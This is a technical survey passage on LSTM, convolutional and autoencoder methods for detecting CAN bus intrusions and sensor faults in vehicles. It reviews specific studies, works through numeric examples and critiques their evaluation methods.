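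Pawelec and colleagues trained their LSTM on part of a 141-second recording of normal driving. They then connected a small computer to the car's diagnostic port and injected one false payload repeatedly for about 15 seconds. On the identifier that appears to carry the four wheel speeds, the probability fell to nearly zero during the attack but not before it. On the identifier for the reversing lights, it was extremely low with or without an attack. They concluded that the method is promising for continuous signals, but choosing a threshold in advance "seems problematic".

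Signals that depend on a driver's decisions, such as the one for the reversing lights, are generally hard to predict. Wheel speed changes gradually because a car is heavy, so its recent values help predict the next one, but the recent values of a reversing-light signal don't show when the driver will select reverse. Suppose such a signal changes twice in 1,000 messages and the network always predicts no change. Its errors are all 0 except for two errors of 1, so the mean error is 0.002 and the standard deviation is about 0.045. Each normal gear change therefore produces an error about 22 standard deviations above the mean. Pawelec and colleagues suggest adding other identifiers to the input, which might help if, for instance, the gear lever's position appears elsewhere on the bus.

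Two design choices may have worsened the results. The researchers calculated the normal mean and variance on the training data, where errors are usually smaller than on a new drive. They also used an output function (softmax) that forces the 64 predicted values to add up to 1, so the network can't confidently predict that several bits are 1 at once. But the test was easy in one respect, because the car's own control unit was apparently still sending, which made the payloads jump between true and false values. In a masquerade attack that repeats one payload, all ten inputs would soon be copies of it, and the network might well predict the next copy correctly.

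*In-Vehicle Network Attack Detection Using Deep Neural Networks* (Desta, 2022) extends bit prediction to the 21 most frequent identifiers, which make up 94% of the test vehicle's traffic. Its detector, MLIDS, has one small LSTM for each identifier. For every bit of the next payload, the LSTM gives the probability that it will be 1. The error is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the value that arrived. If the LSTM puts the probability of a 1 at 0.99, the loss is 0.01 when a 1 arrives and 4.6 when a 0 arrives. To get a single anomaly score for the whole bus, MLIDS averages the losses over the 64 bits, then over all messages with the same identifier in a window of half a second to two seconds, and then over the identifiers, weighted by how often each occurs.

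Desta recorded about 14 hours of traffic, or 36 million messages, and edited three kinds of attack into it. One inserted a randomly chosen genuine message every 0.01 seconds, one deleted a message at the same rate, and one inserted random payloads. With windows of one or two seconds, MLIDS made no errors. With half-second windows, it caught 96% of the deletion attacks, but only 52% of its deletion alarms were correct. Desta attributes this to some windows containing so few messages that one deletion barely changes the average.

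These attacks are crude. The bus carries about 700 messages a second, and the insertion attack adds one false message for every seven real ones throughout the window. Desta also chose the threshold by hand after plotting the scores of normal and attacked windows. Averaging over the bus could hide an attack that alters the payload of only one of the 21 identifiers.

Using one model per identifier also leaves no model for identifiers that never appear in normal traffic. To test MLIDS on a public dataset with a flood of messages under the identifier 0, Desta had to change the identifier to one that MLIDS had been trained on. A list of permitted identifiers would fill this gap. Separate models also can't compare messages with different identifiers, such as those for pedal angle and engine speed. CANet addresses this by joining its LSTMs in an autoencoder.

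### Predicting the order of messages

An LSTM can also learn the order in which identifiers appear, without using the payload. Desta's network, which came before MLIDS, gives every identifier a probability of coming next. The detector raises an alarm if the wrong identifier arrives or if the log loss over a run of messages is too high.

Desta compared the LSTM with a transition matrix, a table of which identifier may follow which. The table's alarms were almost always right, but it caught only about 40% of attacks, because a false message often arrives after an identifier that it may legitimately follow. The LSTM uses a longer sequence. It raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.953 on spoofed gear messages, but only from 0.628 to 0.63 on spoofed engine-speed messages. Desta calls the results "not very accurate". Memory of order is an advantage over the table, but both attacks add so many messages under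 one identifier that counting them would be simpler and probably better. The LSTM also can't detect a masquerade attack that preserves the order of identifiers.

### Whole payloads or single signals?

*Detecting Malicious Anomalies in Heavy-Duty Vehicular Networks Using Long Short-Term Memory Models* (2025) compares LSTMs trained on full 64-bit payloads with LSTMs trained on one signal each. This comparison is hard to do on cars, but heavy vehicles such as trucks use J1939, a protocol whose published standard gives the meaning of many signals. The full-payload design comes from a 2016 detector for cars by Taylor, Leblanc and Japkowicz. The data come from eight hours of driving in a 2014 truck, and the models cover twelve signals in four types of engine and transmission message.

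The researchers cut the test recordings into three-second segments and altered the payloads in some of them without changing the timing. In the "field modification" attacks, they replaced one signal with a constant, with random values or with a stretch of its earlier values. In the replay attacks, they replaced the next value with one from earlier in the recording.

Single-signal models were generally better at detecting field modifications. For the speeds of the transmission's input and output shafts, they reached an AUC above 0.95, about 40% higher than the full-payload model. Full-payload models were usually better at detecting replays, probably because replaying a payload changes all of its signals together, which gives the model several small inconsistencies to detect instead of one. The exception was engine speed, for which the single-signal model did better by more than 20%. For gear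 ratios, which take few distinct values, the full-payload model detected both attacks better.

The type of signal mattered as much as the design. The speeds of heavy rotating parts gave the best results. Engine torque, including the torque the driver requests with the pedal, gave AUCs only somewhat above 0.75, and the maximum available torque did worse. This fits what Pawelec and colleagues found on the reversing lights. An LSTM is more useful where physics limits how fast a signal can change than where a person can change it at will.

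The comparison is limited because the researchers did not test both designs on exactly the same altered data, and they tuned the settings on one signal and one message type before applying them to the rest. They also miscalculate the number of false alarms. They take a precision of 0.9975 to mean 25 false alarms in every 10,000 messages, or 2.5 billion a year for a fleet of 130 trucks. But precision is the share of alarms that are correct, so 25 of every 10,000 alarms were false, in a test set with many attacks. That figure can't be converted into a number per year without the false positive rate.

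### Does the last step need labelled attacks?

Some detectors replace the threshold with a classifier. *Anomaly Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using LSTM and Gaussian Naïve Bayes* (Mansourian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains an LSTM on attack-free data to predict the next CAN message, then uses a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier to sort the prediction errors into "normal" and "attack".

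A Gaussian naive Bayes classifier fits one bell curve to the errors of each class and assigns a new error to the class that makes it more probable. It normally needs labelled attacks to fit the attack curve. Suppose normal errors have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, as before, and errors in the labelled attacks have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If both classes are equally common, the classifier puts the boundary at about 0.42. The boundary would move if the labelled attacks produced a different spread of errors.

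The LSTM is therefore a one-class model, but the whole detector is a supervised classifier unless the attack curve comes from some other source. Mansourian and colleagues report accuracy and F1 of nearly 100% on Car-Hacking and on the Survival Analysis dataset, ahead of a one-class SVM, an autoencoder and an isolation forest (which scores a point by how few random splits separate it from the others). None of these three needs attack labels, so part of the lead may come from the labels rather than the LSTM. Both datasets also contain attacks that are easy to detect.

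Gao and colleagues use labels openly, in work on CAN-FD, a newer version of the bus with payloads of up to 64 bytes. One of their LSTMs flags suspicious messages, and a second identifies the type of attack, including ramps. The second has an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to the time steps that matter most for the decision. They recorded traffic from real vehicles, generated the attacks themselves, and report accuracy 1.44% higher than an earlier LSTM and 1.01% higher than an earlier combination of CNN and LSTM. Training on ramps partly avoids the drift problem, since the classifier can learn the shape of a whole ramp instead of depending on one large error. It may still miss a ramp slower than those in its training data.

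Malini and Mary combine convolutional layers with a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each window both forwards and backwards. They label a window as an attack if it contains at least one false message. On driving data from a 2020 edition of Car-Hacking, their classifier reached an F1 of 0.965 and an AUC of 0.997. A detector that reads backwards has to wait for the whole window to fill.

### Computing cost, and ATHENA's timing rules

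Each step of an LSTM needs the hidden state from the previous step, so a computer can't process all the readings in a window at once, as it can with a CNN. Desta gave each MLIDS model a single LSTM layer because he considered more layers too computationally demanding for this use. In the truck experiments, the search for good settings took 67 hours for one single-signal model and 182 hours for one full-payload model. The full-payload model had 512 units per layer instead of 64 and used 40 past messages as input instead of 10. An LSTM layer with 512 units and 64 inputs has about 1.2 million weights, while one with 64 units and 16 inputs has about 21,000.

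*ATHENA*, the 2025 detector based on a car's physical characteristics, avoids this overhead during detection by turning the LSTM's predictions into rules. For each identifier, the LSTM trains on the intervals between normal messages, scaled to the range from 0 to 1. The system then subtracts two standard deviations from the predicted interval and stores the result as the shortest interval allowed, so checking a message takes a single comparison. If the prediction is 100 milliseconds and the standard deviation is 2 milliseconds, a message that arrives less than 96 milliseconds after the previous one breaks the rule. The LSTM is useful because intervals aren't always fixed. In the ROAD dataset, one identifier keeps to 0.10 seconds, while the interval of another shifts over a longer period.

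Timing rules can't detect a masquerade attack, so ATHENA has a second set of rules for payloads. A more powerful computer outside the car derives these rules without an LSTM, by finding which changes in different signals regularly occur together. The table shows the share of attacks in the ROAD dataset that ATHENA caught, and the share that an LSTM caught without ATHENA's other components.

| Attack | LSTM alone | ATHENA |
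|---|---|---|
| False wheel speeds | 0.05% | 100% |
| Coolant warning | 93% | 100% |
| Maximum speedometer | 98% | 98% |
| Reversing lights | 98% | 98% |
| False wheel speeds, masquerade | 0.05% | 96% |
| Coolant warning, masquerade | 30% | 82% |
| Maximum speedometer, masquerade | about 2% | 92% |
| Reversing lights, masquerade | 5% | 77% |

The 2% recall is calculated from the paper's precision (0.52) and F1 (0.04) for the LSTM on this attack. The paper prints 92.31% instead, which is probably a copying error because it is identical to ATHENA's recall on the same attack. Several of ATHENA's F1 values for masquerade attacks also don't match the precision and recall printed beside them, so small differences in these results mean little.

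The large differences are still informative. On three of the four ordinary attacks, where extra messages disturb the timing, the LSTM does well by itself. On masquerade attacks, it misses most of the false messages, and nearly all of ATHENA's advantage comes from the payload rules. Those rules also cause false alarms, which made up more than a quarter of ATHENA's alarms on the coolant and reversing-light masquerades. We can conclude little from this comparison about LSTMs that predict payloads, like those of Pawelec and colleagues, which at least receive the part of the message that a masquerade changes.

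## How does a convolutional network detect anomalies?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) measures how well each stretch of a series or an image matches a set of small learned filters. Like an LSTM, it can be a predictor trained on normal data, but in vehicle research it is often a supervised classifier. Many of the highest CNN scores come from such classifiers, and those scores only show that the network recognises the kinds of anomaly in its training data.

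### One filter, worked by hand

A filter is a short list of weights. At each position in the series, the network multiplies the weights by the readings they cover and adds up the results:

*y*(*t*) = *w*₀ *x*(*t*) + *w*₁ *x*(*t* + 1) + … + *w*ₖ₋₁ *x*(*t* + *k* − 1) + *b*

Here *k* is the length of the filter and *b* is a learned offset. The filter (−1, 1) with *b* = 0 subtracts each reading from the next one. For the speeds 20, 20, 20, 27, 20, it gives 0, 0, 7, −7, so a spike in a single reading produces two large outputs with opposite signs.

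Most CNNs then replace negative outputs with 0, a step called ReLU. This would erase the −7, so the network needs a second filter, (1, −1), to detect the fall. Training sets these weights.

A constant offset is harder to detect. Suppose the true speed is 20 throughout, but the sensor reports 20, 20, 23, 23, 23, 20, 20. The filter (−1, 1) gives 0, 3, 0, 0, −3, 0. The output is nonzero only where the offset starts and ends, so a window entirely inside the offset gives all zeros, just as correct readings would.

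A second sensor solves this problem, because a filter can cover several signals at once. With a weight of 1 on the wheel speed and −1 on the GPS speed, the filter outputs 3 for as long as the offset lasts. It also detects a slow drift once the two speeds are far enough apart, but it misses an error that both sensors share.

A CNN needs few weights because it uses the same filters at every position. A layer of 64 filters of length 3 over 16 signals has about 3,100 weights, compared with about 21,000 for an LSTM layer with 64 units and the same 16 inputs.

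### How far back can a CNN look?

The receptive field is the number of readings that can affect one output. Stacking layers enlarges it, and so does dilation, which leaves gaps between the readings that a filter covers. A filter of length 3 with a dilation of 4 uses the readings at *t*, *t* + 4 and *t* + 8. For layers with filters of length *k* and dilations *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, the receptive field is

*R* = 1 + (*k* − 1)(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ)

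Three layers with filters of length 3 and dilations of 1, 2 and 4 cover 1 + 2 × 7 = 15 readings, or 1.5 seconds at ten readings a second. Without dilation, they would cover only 7 readings.

If the dilation keeps doubling, nine layers cover 1,023 readings, or more than a minute and a half. An LSTM would need 1,023 sequential steps to process the same readings, while a CNN needs only nine. But a reading outside the CNN's receptive field has no effect on the output, whereas an LSTM's memory is limited but has no fixed cutoff.

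### Predictor or classifier?

A convolutional network can predict a reading if its filters cover only earlier readings. Training and scoring then work as they do for an LSTM, and slow drift causes the same problem.

Relatively few researchers seem to have used CNNs on vehicle sensor data without anomaly labels. In one example cited in *CAV-AD* (Rahman, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2024), Cherdo and colleagues tested small convolutional and recurrent networks on time series from car sensors. They combined these unsupervised models with a "semi-supervised" method for setting the anomaly threshold.

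A classifier instead gives the probability that a window is anomalous, and training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels. In *Sensor Data Based Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Rajendar and Kaliappan trained such a classifier, a five-layer network, on SPMD recordings with injected spikes. It was 99.40% accurate, ahead of an isolation forest and a support vector machine. Because they injected only spikes, this result doesn't show how the network would respond to a sensor that freezes or drifts.

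### A CNN with a Kalman filter

In *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Identification in Automated Vehicles*, van Wyk, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested another classifier on unfamiliar anomalies, combining a CNN with a Kalman filter. The experiments also form a chapter of van Wyk's doctoral thesis, *Real-Time Prediction and Decision Making in Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2019).

The data come from a single SPMD vehicle on a trip of 2,980 seconds. Three sensors recorded its wheel-based speed, GPS speed and acceleration. The detector works in three steps:

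1. It takes the last ten readings from all three sensors, which gives a grid of 3 × 10 numbers covering one second.
2. Three CNNs, one for each sensor, classify this grid. In training, the label for a sensor is "anomalous" if any of its ten readings is false.
3. The detector excludes any sensor that its CNN flags. A Kalman filter then checks each remaining sensor by computing *ν*²/*S*, where *ν* is the difference between the reading and the filter's prediction, and *S* is the expected variance of that difference. A value above a threshold *γ* raises an alarm.

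If the reading differs from the prediction by 0.6 metres per second and the expected variance is 0.04, the test value is 9. Van Wyk tried thresholds from 1 to 50 and kept the one with the best F1 score, so even the Kalman filter depended partly on labelled anomalies.

Van Wyk injected spikes, bias, gradual drift and "constant" anomalies, in which a sensor holds one wrong value for a while. In one set of experiments, the CNNs were trained on a single type and tested on all four. The table compares their F1 scores with those of CNNs trained on all four types.

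| Training data | Wheel-based speed | GPS speed | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes only | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Constant values only | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradual drift only | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Bias only | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| All four types | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| All four types, with Kalman filter | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The CNNs trained on spikes missed between 36% and 56% of the anomalous windows, even though the test data included spikes. Their precision was at least 95%, so checking for false alarms would not have revealed the missed anomalies. Networks trained on longer anomalies did better, probably because constant values, bias and drift resemble each other, but a real fault might not resemble any of them.

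Adding the Kalman filter to a fully trained CNN raised F1 by at most about 0.02. Van Wyk attributes the gain to the first moments of an anomaly, when only one or two of the ten readings in the window are false and the CNN may not react yet. The Kalman filter alone scored between 0.87 and 0.93. Van Wyk reports that CNNs consistently did better than LSTMs in preliminary experiments, but gives no scores for the LSTMs.

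The F1 scores overstate how well the network detects anomalies because anomalies were extremely common in the test data. The stated anomaly rate of 5% is the chance that a new anomaly starts at each time step, not the share of anomalous readings. When each anomaly is a drift of 20 readings, the chance that a given time step falls within one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance that a window of ten readings overlaps with a drift is about 77%. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply nearly the same shares.

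With anomalies this common, a detector that flagged every window would have an F1 of 0.87. The CNN scored 0.95 on the gentlest two-second drift, and the Kalman filter scored 0.87. These scores aren't directly comparable either, because the filter's appears to be based on single readings and the CNN's on windows. When van Wyk lowered the anomaly rate to 1% in the test data with all four anomaly types, the CNN's F1 fell to between 0.86 and 0.94.

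### Does attention help with unfamiliar anomalies?

*Anomaly Detection in Automated Vehicles Using Multistage Attention-based Convolutional Neural Network* (Javed, Usman and colleagues, 2020) presents a larger classifier for the same data. Three convolutional layers extract features, an LSTM processes them in order, and an attention mechanism weights the time steps.

When the training and test data contained the same type of anomaly, the gains over the CNN with a Kalman filter were mostly small. For example, F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.70 on the smallest spikes and from 0.974 to 0.976 on the largest two-second drifts.

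Javed and colleagues also report gains of up to 3.24 percentage points on mixed anomalies. But the baseline scores are identical to those of van Wyk's CNNs that trained on one type of anomaly and had no Kalman filter. The new network's scores are close to these, at 0.78, 0.73 and 0.64 for spikes. If Javed and colleagues followed the same procedure, as seems likely, adding an LSTM and attention did little to help the network with unfamiliar anomalies, and much less than training on all four types did.

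The last step of the published pseudocode is also wrong. It returns the correct label from the test data whatever the network predicts, which would give a perfect score. The mistake is presumably only in the write-up, since the reported scores are far from perfect.

### CAV-AD and its hand-written rule

CAV-AD, Rahman and colleagues' detector, is another supervised classifier for the SPMD data. In each of two layers, it applies filters of every length from 1 to half the window in parallel, which avoids having to choose a single length. For a window of ten readings, the lengths run from 1 to 5. A filter of length *p* followed by one of length *q* covers *p* + *q* − 1 readings, so the combinations cover from 1 to 9 readings. Training then determines which combinations matter.

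CAV-AD was at least 99.3% accurate on spikes for every sensor, but its F1 was only 0.83 to 0.89. On constant anomalies, its accuracy was about 98% and its F1 was 0.91 to 0.96. The accuracy on spikes means little because spikes were rare. Each time step had a 5% chance of a spike in one of the three sensors, so fewer than 2% of a single sensor's readings were false, and a detector that never raised an alarm would be about 98% accurate. For the wheel-based speed, the published scores imply more than 100 false alarms per hour of driving.

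Before the CNN receives the data, CAV-AD passes it through an "amplification block" that compares each reading with the next. If the difference exceeds a threshold *α*, or is exactly zero, the block multiplies the reading by a factor *β* and adds the result to the original. Suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1, and the speeds are 20, 20.1, 27, 20.2, 20.3. The block doubles the 27 to 54 and the 20.1 before it to 40.2, because each differs from the next reading by more than 2.

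The amplification step is already a hand-written anomaly detector, since it marks readings that jump or stay the same. Rahman and colleagues apply it to both the training and test data, so the CNN mostly has to recognise numbers that this step has enlarged. They show that performance drops without amplification, but they don't test amplification without the CNN, so it is unclear how much the CNN contributes.

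A simple limit on acceleration might be enough to detect spikes in the speed sensors. Rahman and colleagues multiply a random draw with variance 0.01 by 1,000, which gives spikes with a standard deviation of 100 metres per second. Even if 0.01 was meant to be the standard deviation, a typical spike would change the measured speed by 10 metres per second in a tenth of a second, about ten times the acceleration of gravity. Flagging any acceleration greater than gravity would catch more than 90% of such spikes.

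The rule would be less useful for other faults. A drift of 4 metres per second over 20 readings changes the speed by only about 0.2 per reading, too little to exceed a threshold meant for spikes. Two equal readings in a row can also occur in normal driving if the car holds a steady speed and the sensor rounds its output. Rahman and colleagues note that the best *α* may differ between spikes and constant anomalies, but the type of anomaly isn't known in advance.

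CAV-AD also uses a Kalman filter to identify which sensor is under attack. According to the published algorithm, the filter makes predictions from the clean recording, and the detector compares them with the altered one. It reports a sensor as malicious if the difference exceeds 2. A moving car has no clean copy of the data, so the filter would have to work with the false readings. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the method would identify an attacked sensor on the road.

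Rahman and colleagues claim that CAV-AD improves F1 on spikes by 5 to 27 percentage points over earlier methods. This matches the gap between CAV-AD and those of van Wyk's CNNs that were trained only on spikes but tested on all four anomaly types. Judging from the published scores, about a quarter of the windows in van Wyk's test were anomalous, compared with about 2% of the readings in CAV-AD's. Because the tests differed, the claimed improvement is not reliable.

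### CAN identifiers as a picture

On the CAN bus, a CNN can treat a run of messages as a small black-and-white image. In *Supervised Contrastive ResNet and Transfer Learning for the In-vehicle Intrusion Detection System* (2022), each message's identifier becomes a row of 29 bits, the length of the extended identifiers that some vehicles use, and 29 successive messages form a 29-by-29 square of zeros and ones. The regular timing of normal traffic produces recurring patterns in these squares. A flood of messages with the identifier 0 produces a block of rows containing only zeros.

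Song, Woo and Kim (2020), in *In-vehicle network intrusion detection using deep convolutional neural network*, used a CNN on such blocks of identifiers. They took Inception-ResNet, a large image-recognition network, removed parts that CAN traffic didn't require, and trained the result as a supervised classifier on data from a real vehicle. It had lower error rates and missed fewer attacks than conventional machine-learning methods.

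The 2022 detector uses a smaller version of ResNet, a network whose "skip connections" add the input of a group of layers to the group's output. These connections make deep networks easier to train because they give the corrections made in training a short path back to the early layers. The smaller version has a quarter as many channels (the outputs of different filters) in each layer. This cuts the number of weights to roughly a sixteenth, because the number in most layers is proportional to the input channels multiplied by the output channels.

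Both networks ignore the payload, so a masquerade attack that preserves the order of messages produces exactly the same picture as normal traffic.

Malini and Mary's hybrid of a CNN and a bidirectional LSTM takes windows of 32 messages, each represented by 10 numbers: the identifier, the payload length and eight payload bytes. Its F1 score for detecting flood, fuzzing, spoofing and replay attacks was 0.965, compared with 0.882 for a CNN alone and 0.914 for a bidirectional LSTM alone. This suggests that local patterns and longer sequences carry different information about the attacks.

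The definition of an attacked window mattered about as much as the choice of network. When Malini and Mary labelled each window by its last message only, instead of by whether it contained any false message, the hybrid's F1 fell to 0.879. The share of windows labelled as attacks also fell, from 36% to 8%, so the two scores come from quite different tasks.

Overlap between windows may also have raised the scores. Each window shares half of its messages with the next, and Malini and Mary divided the windows into ten parts for training and testing. If they assigned windows to parts at random, nearly every test window had a neighbour in the training data. Choosing a separate threshold for each part was less of a problem, because a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 of 0.964, almost the same as the main result.

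### How CNN features reveal unfamiliar scenes

The filters are small squares that move across the camera image. Early layers usually respond to edges and colours, and later layers to more complex shapes such as wheels or windows. For each region of the image, a late layer produces a list of numbers, or features, that describes what is there. Researchers can use these features to detect unfamiliar objects without any examples of them.

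One method is to pass many normal road images through a CNN that has already learned to recognise ordinary objects. The engineer records the features *f* and calculates their mean *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ*, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The anomaly score of a new region is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

*s* = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)

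Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with means of 2 and 5 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. A region with the features 4 and 6 is four standard deviations from the mean on the first and one on the second, so its score is 4² + 1² = 17. A typical normal region scores about 2. Because the features belong to particular regions, the detector can also show where in the image the unfamiliar object is.

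This is one-class training in the sense that it uses no examples of anomalies, although the CNN itself usually needed labelled images of ordinary objects. Van Wyk cites an early use of CNNs for a related task by Christiansen and colleagues (2016), who looked for anomalies in camera images from autonomous farm machinery.

A simpler method is to raise an alarm if the recognition network gives no class a high probability. But the network can give a high probability to an object unlike any in its training data, because the probabilities must add up to 1 across the classes it was trained on, and there is no class for "something else". For example, if an overturned trailer gets raw scores of 8 for "truck", 2 for "car" and 1 for "bus", the usual formula (softmax) turns these into a probability of 99.7% for "truck".

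Distances between features avoid this problem, but they depend on what the CNN has learned to distinguish. If the CNN has learned to ignore which way a car faces, a car driving the wrong way will have ordinary features. Snow or darkness can also shift the features of the whole image and make a harmless road look unfamiliar.

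## How does an autoencoder detect anomalies?

An autoencoder compresses each input and then reconstructs it. Training on normal data makes the network good at reconstructing normal inputs, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. Autoencoders are especially useful for checking signals against each other. An LSTM that predicts a speed signal from its past values tends to follow a slow drift, but an autoencoder that also receives a second speed signal can detect that the two no longer agree.

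### Encoder, bottleneck and decoder

The encoder *f* turns an input *x* into a code *z*, usually a much shorter list of numbers. The decoder *g* turns the code into a reconstruction of the same size as the input. The bottleneck is the narrow layer that holds the code. The anomaly score is usually the squared reconstruction error:

*s*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *g*(*f*(*x*))‖²

The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction. The reconstruction loss is the average of this error over the normal training data, and training adjusts the weights of the encoder and decoder to minimize this loss. Training needs no labels, because each input is also the target output.

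Without a bottleneck, the network could copy its input. A window of 50 readings from four signals contains 200 numbers, which a code of ten numbers cannot store separately, so the network can reconstruct the window well only by using regularities in the data. In a given gear, for example, engine speed and wheel speed rise together, so the code can hold one speed and the gear, and the decoder can work out the other speed. If a faulty sensor breaks this relation, no code describes the input accurately, and the reconstruction should be closer to normal driving than the input is.

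This usual argument for autoencoders is incomplete, because the loss rewards good reconstructions of normal data but does not penalise good reconstructions of anomalies.

### A worked example with two speeds

Suppose an autoencoder receives a car's wheel speed *v*₁ and GPS speed *v*₂, in metres per second, and its code is a single number. In normal driving the two speeds agree apart from a little noise, so the training data lie close to the line on which they are equal. If both sensors are about equally noisy, the best linear autoencoder takes the average as its code and gives it back twice:

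*z* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂)/2, with the reconstruction (*z*, *z*)

For the reading (20, 10), the code is 15 and the reconstruction is (15, 15), so the squared error is 5² + 5² = 50. For a normal reading such as (20, 20.4), the squared error is 0.08. In general, the score is (*v*₁ − *v*₂)²/2. The autoencoder has learned, without any hand-written rule, to give a high score when the speeds differ too much.

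The errors can also help identify the faulty signal, but two sensors aren't enough. Both speeds in the example have an error of 5, so the errors don't show which one is wrong. With a third speed sensor and readings of 20, 10 and 20, the average is 16.7 and the squared errors are 11, 44 and 11. The faulty sensor now has the largest error, but the fault has also raised the errors of the other two.

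Suppose both sensors report 60, although no speed in the training data exceeded 30. The autoencoder reconstructs (60, 60) perfectly and gives it a score of 0, because it has learned the line but not where normal driving ends on it.

### Anomalies that an autoencoder reconstructs well

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct anomalies that lie far from all normal data. They revisit the theory for linear autoencoders, then demonstrate the failure in non-linear ones with experiments on tabular data and real images. They warn that this failure could be dangerous in safety-critical applications.

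A non-linear network can have the same problem. If the two-speed autoencoder applies ReLU to its code, positive averages pass through unchanged, so it still reconstructs (60, 60) perfectly. More layers can bend the line within the range of the training data, but far enough outside that range, a network built from ReLU layers becomes a straight-line function again, and the line may continue in the direction of the anomaly.

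The simplest remedy is a separate limit on each signal, which would flag any speed above 30. Another is to check the code as well as the reconstruction error, since the code for (60, 60) is 60 and no code in training exceeded 30. Both remedies would also raise a false alarm on the car's first trip at 33 metres per second on a fast motorway. Neither would help if both sensors reported 25 at a true speed of 20, because (25, 25) is an ordinary reading and detecting the error takes a third source of information.

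A smaller code also makes copying harder. With a code of two numbers, the example autoencoder could reproduce every pair of speeds, including (20, 10), and would never raise an alarm. If it had no code, it could only return the average training speed and would treat fast and slow driving as anomalies. The right size is between these extremes, but an engineer with only normal data can't directly measure how many anomalies a given size would miss.

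### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) builds a check on the code into its training. Its encoder gives two numbers for each entry in the code, a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*. The network draws the entry at random from a bell curve with those values, and the decoder reconstructs the input from the draw. The loss has two parts:

loss = reconstruction error + ½ Σ (*μ*² + *σ*² − 1 − ln *σ*²)

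The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far each bell curve is from a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Minimizing it keeps the codes of normal data close to 0. The random draws force the decoder to give similar outputs for similar codes, since it never receives the same code twice.

In the two-speed example, suppose the training speeds have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 6, and the encoder outputs *μ* = (speed − 15)/6 and *σ* = 0.1. At 15 metres per second, the second part of the loss is about 1.8. At 60, *μ* is 7.5 and the second part is about 30. A detector that uses the whole loss as its anomaly score could therefore flag (60, 60) even if the reconstruction were perfect. Many detectors ignore the second part and score only the reconstruction error.

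### LSTM and convolutional versions

In an LSTM autoencoder, the encoder reads a window one step at a time, and its final hidden state is the code. A second LSTM rebuilds the window from that code. The reconstruction error can be large even when each reading is ordinary by itself, if the readings come in an unusual order. A convolutional autoencoder uses filters to shrink an image or a window in stages and then enlarge it.

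Reconstruction can differ only slightly from prediction. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (Alinezhad Noghre, Danesh Pazho and Tabkhi, 2025) describes both as training on normal video and treating a high loss as a sign of abnormal behaviour. A predictor has to produce a frame it has not yet received, so it can't simply copy that frame.

### CANet: one LSTM for each message identifier

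A CAN bus carries one message at a time, and each message updates only a few signals. This is awkward for an autoencoder that compares signals, because it never receives them all at once. Hanselmann, Dormann and colleagues (2019), in *CANet*, solve the problem with a separate memory for each identifier. The detector works on decoded signals, so it needs the manufacturer's key to the payloads. For every message, it goes through these steps:

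1. The signals in the message go into the LSTM for that identifier, which updates its output. The outputs of the other LSTMs stay as they were.
2. CANet joins the outputs of all the LSTMs end to end. With 20 signals and ten LSTM units per signal, this gives a list of 200 numbers that describes the current state of the bus.
3. Three ordinary layers, with 100, 19 and 20 units, turn the list into a reconstruction of all 20 signals.
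4. CANet compares the signals in the new message with their reconstructions. It ignores the rest because it has no new values for them.

The 200 numbers don't indicate which message came last, so the network must be able to reconstruct any signal at any time. The bottleneck is surprisingly wide, with 19 units for 20 signals.

Each signal has its own threshold, set so that 99.99% of its squared errors on held-out normal data fall below it. CANet raises an alarm if any signal's latest error exceeds its threshold. With 20 signals, at most about 0.2% of normal messages should trigger an alarm. The version with ten units per signal flagged 1.0% of attack-free messages in the SynCAN dataset and 0.6% in data from a real test car, so the normal test data must have differed somewhat from the data used to set the thresholds. At 100 messages a second, a rate of 0.6% would mean a flagged message every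 1.7 seconds on average. Hanselmann and colleagues say that a car would need a detector with no false alarms, and that their score may need refining.

The table shows the share of attacked messages flagged by CANet and by two simpler detectors that used the same kind of threshold. One was an autoencoder that reconstructs the last eight values of a single signal, and the other was an LSTM that predicts the next message with a given identifier.

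| Attack | CANet, SynCAN | Single-signal autoencoder, SynCAN | LSTM predictor, SynCAN | CANet, real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal jumps to a constant value or freezes | 95.5% | 35.5% | 33.0% | 91.3% |
| Signal drifts slowly from its true value | 76.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 70.1% |
| Replay of the signal's earlier values | 90.5% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 87.8% |
| Control unit silenced | 61.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 17.6% |
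| Flood of extra messages | 90.1% | 68.8% | 64.4% | 80.2% |

The replay attack shows most clearly why comparing signals matters. The replayed values are genuine, so a model of a single signal has almost nothing to detect, but CANet can detect that the values don't fit the other signals. The same comparison lets it catch most of a slow drift, once the false value is far enough from the true one.

CANet does worst when an attacker stops a control unit from sending messages, because it receives no timestamps and a missing message produces no reconstruction error of its own. Hanselmann and colleagues point out that a simple timing rule would detect this attack better.

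The real-car results are less certain than the SynCAN ones. Each attack type had only about ten attacks of two to four seconds, compared with about 100 in SynCAN. The researchers also chose the car's signals so that each was related to at least one other, which suits a detector that relies on such relations. CANet's lead was much smaller on drifts in the real data, where the simpler detectors flagged 49% and 58% of the attacked messages.

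Hanselmann and colleagues also count whole attacks, treating an attack as detected if the detector flags at least a given percentage of it. CANet detected most attacks unless that percentage was very high. This criterion is stricter than point adjustment, which gives full credit for a single flagged message. Counting attacks is also closer to what a driver needs than counting messages.

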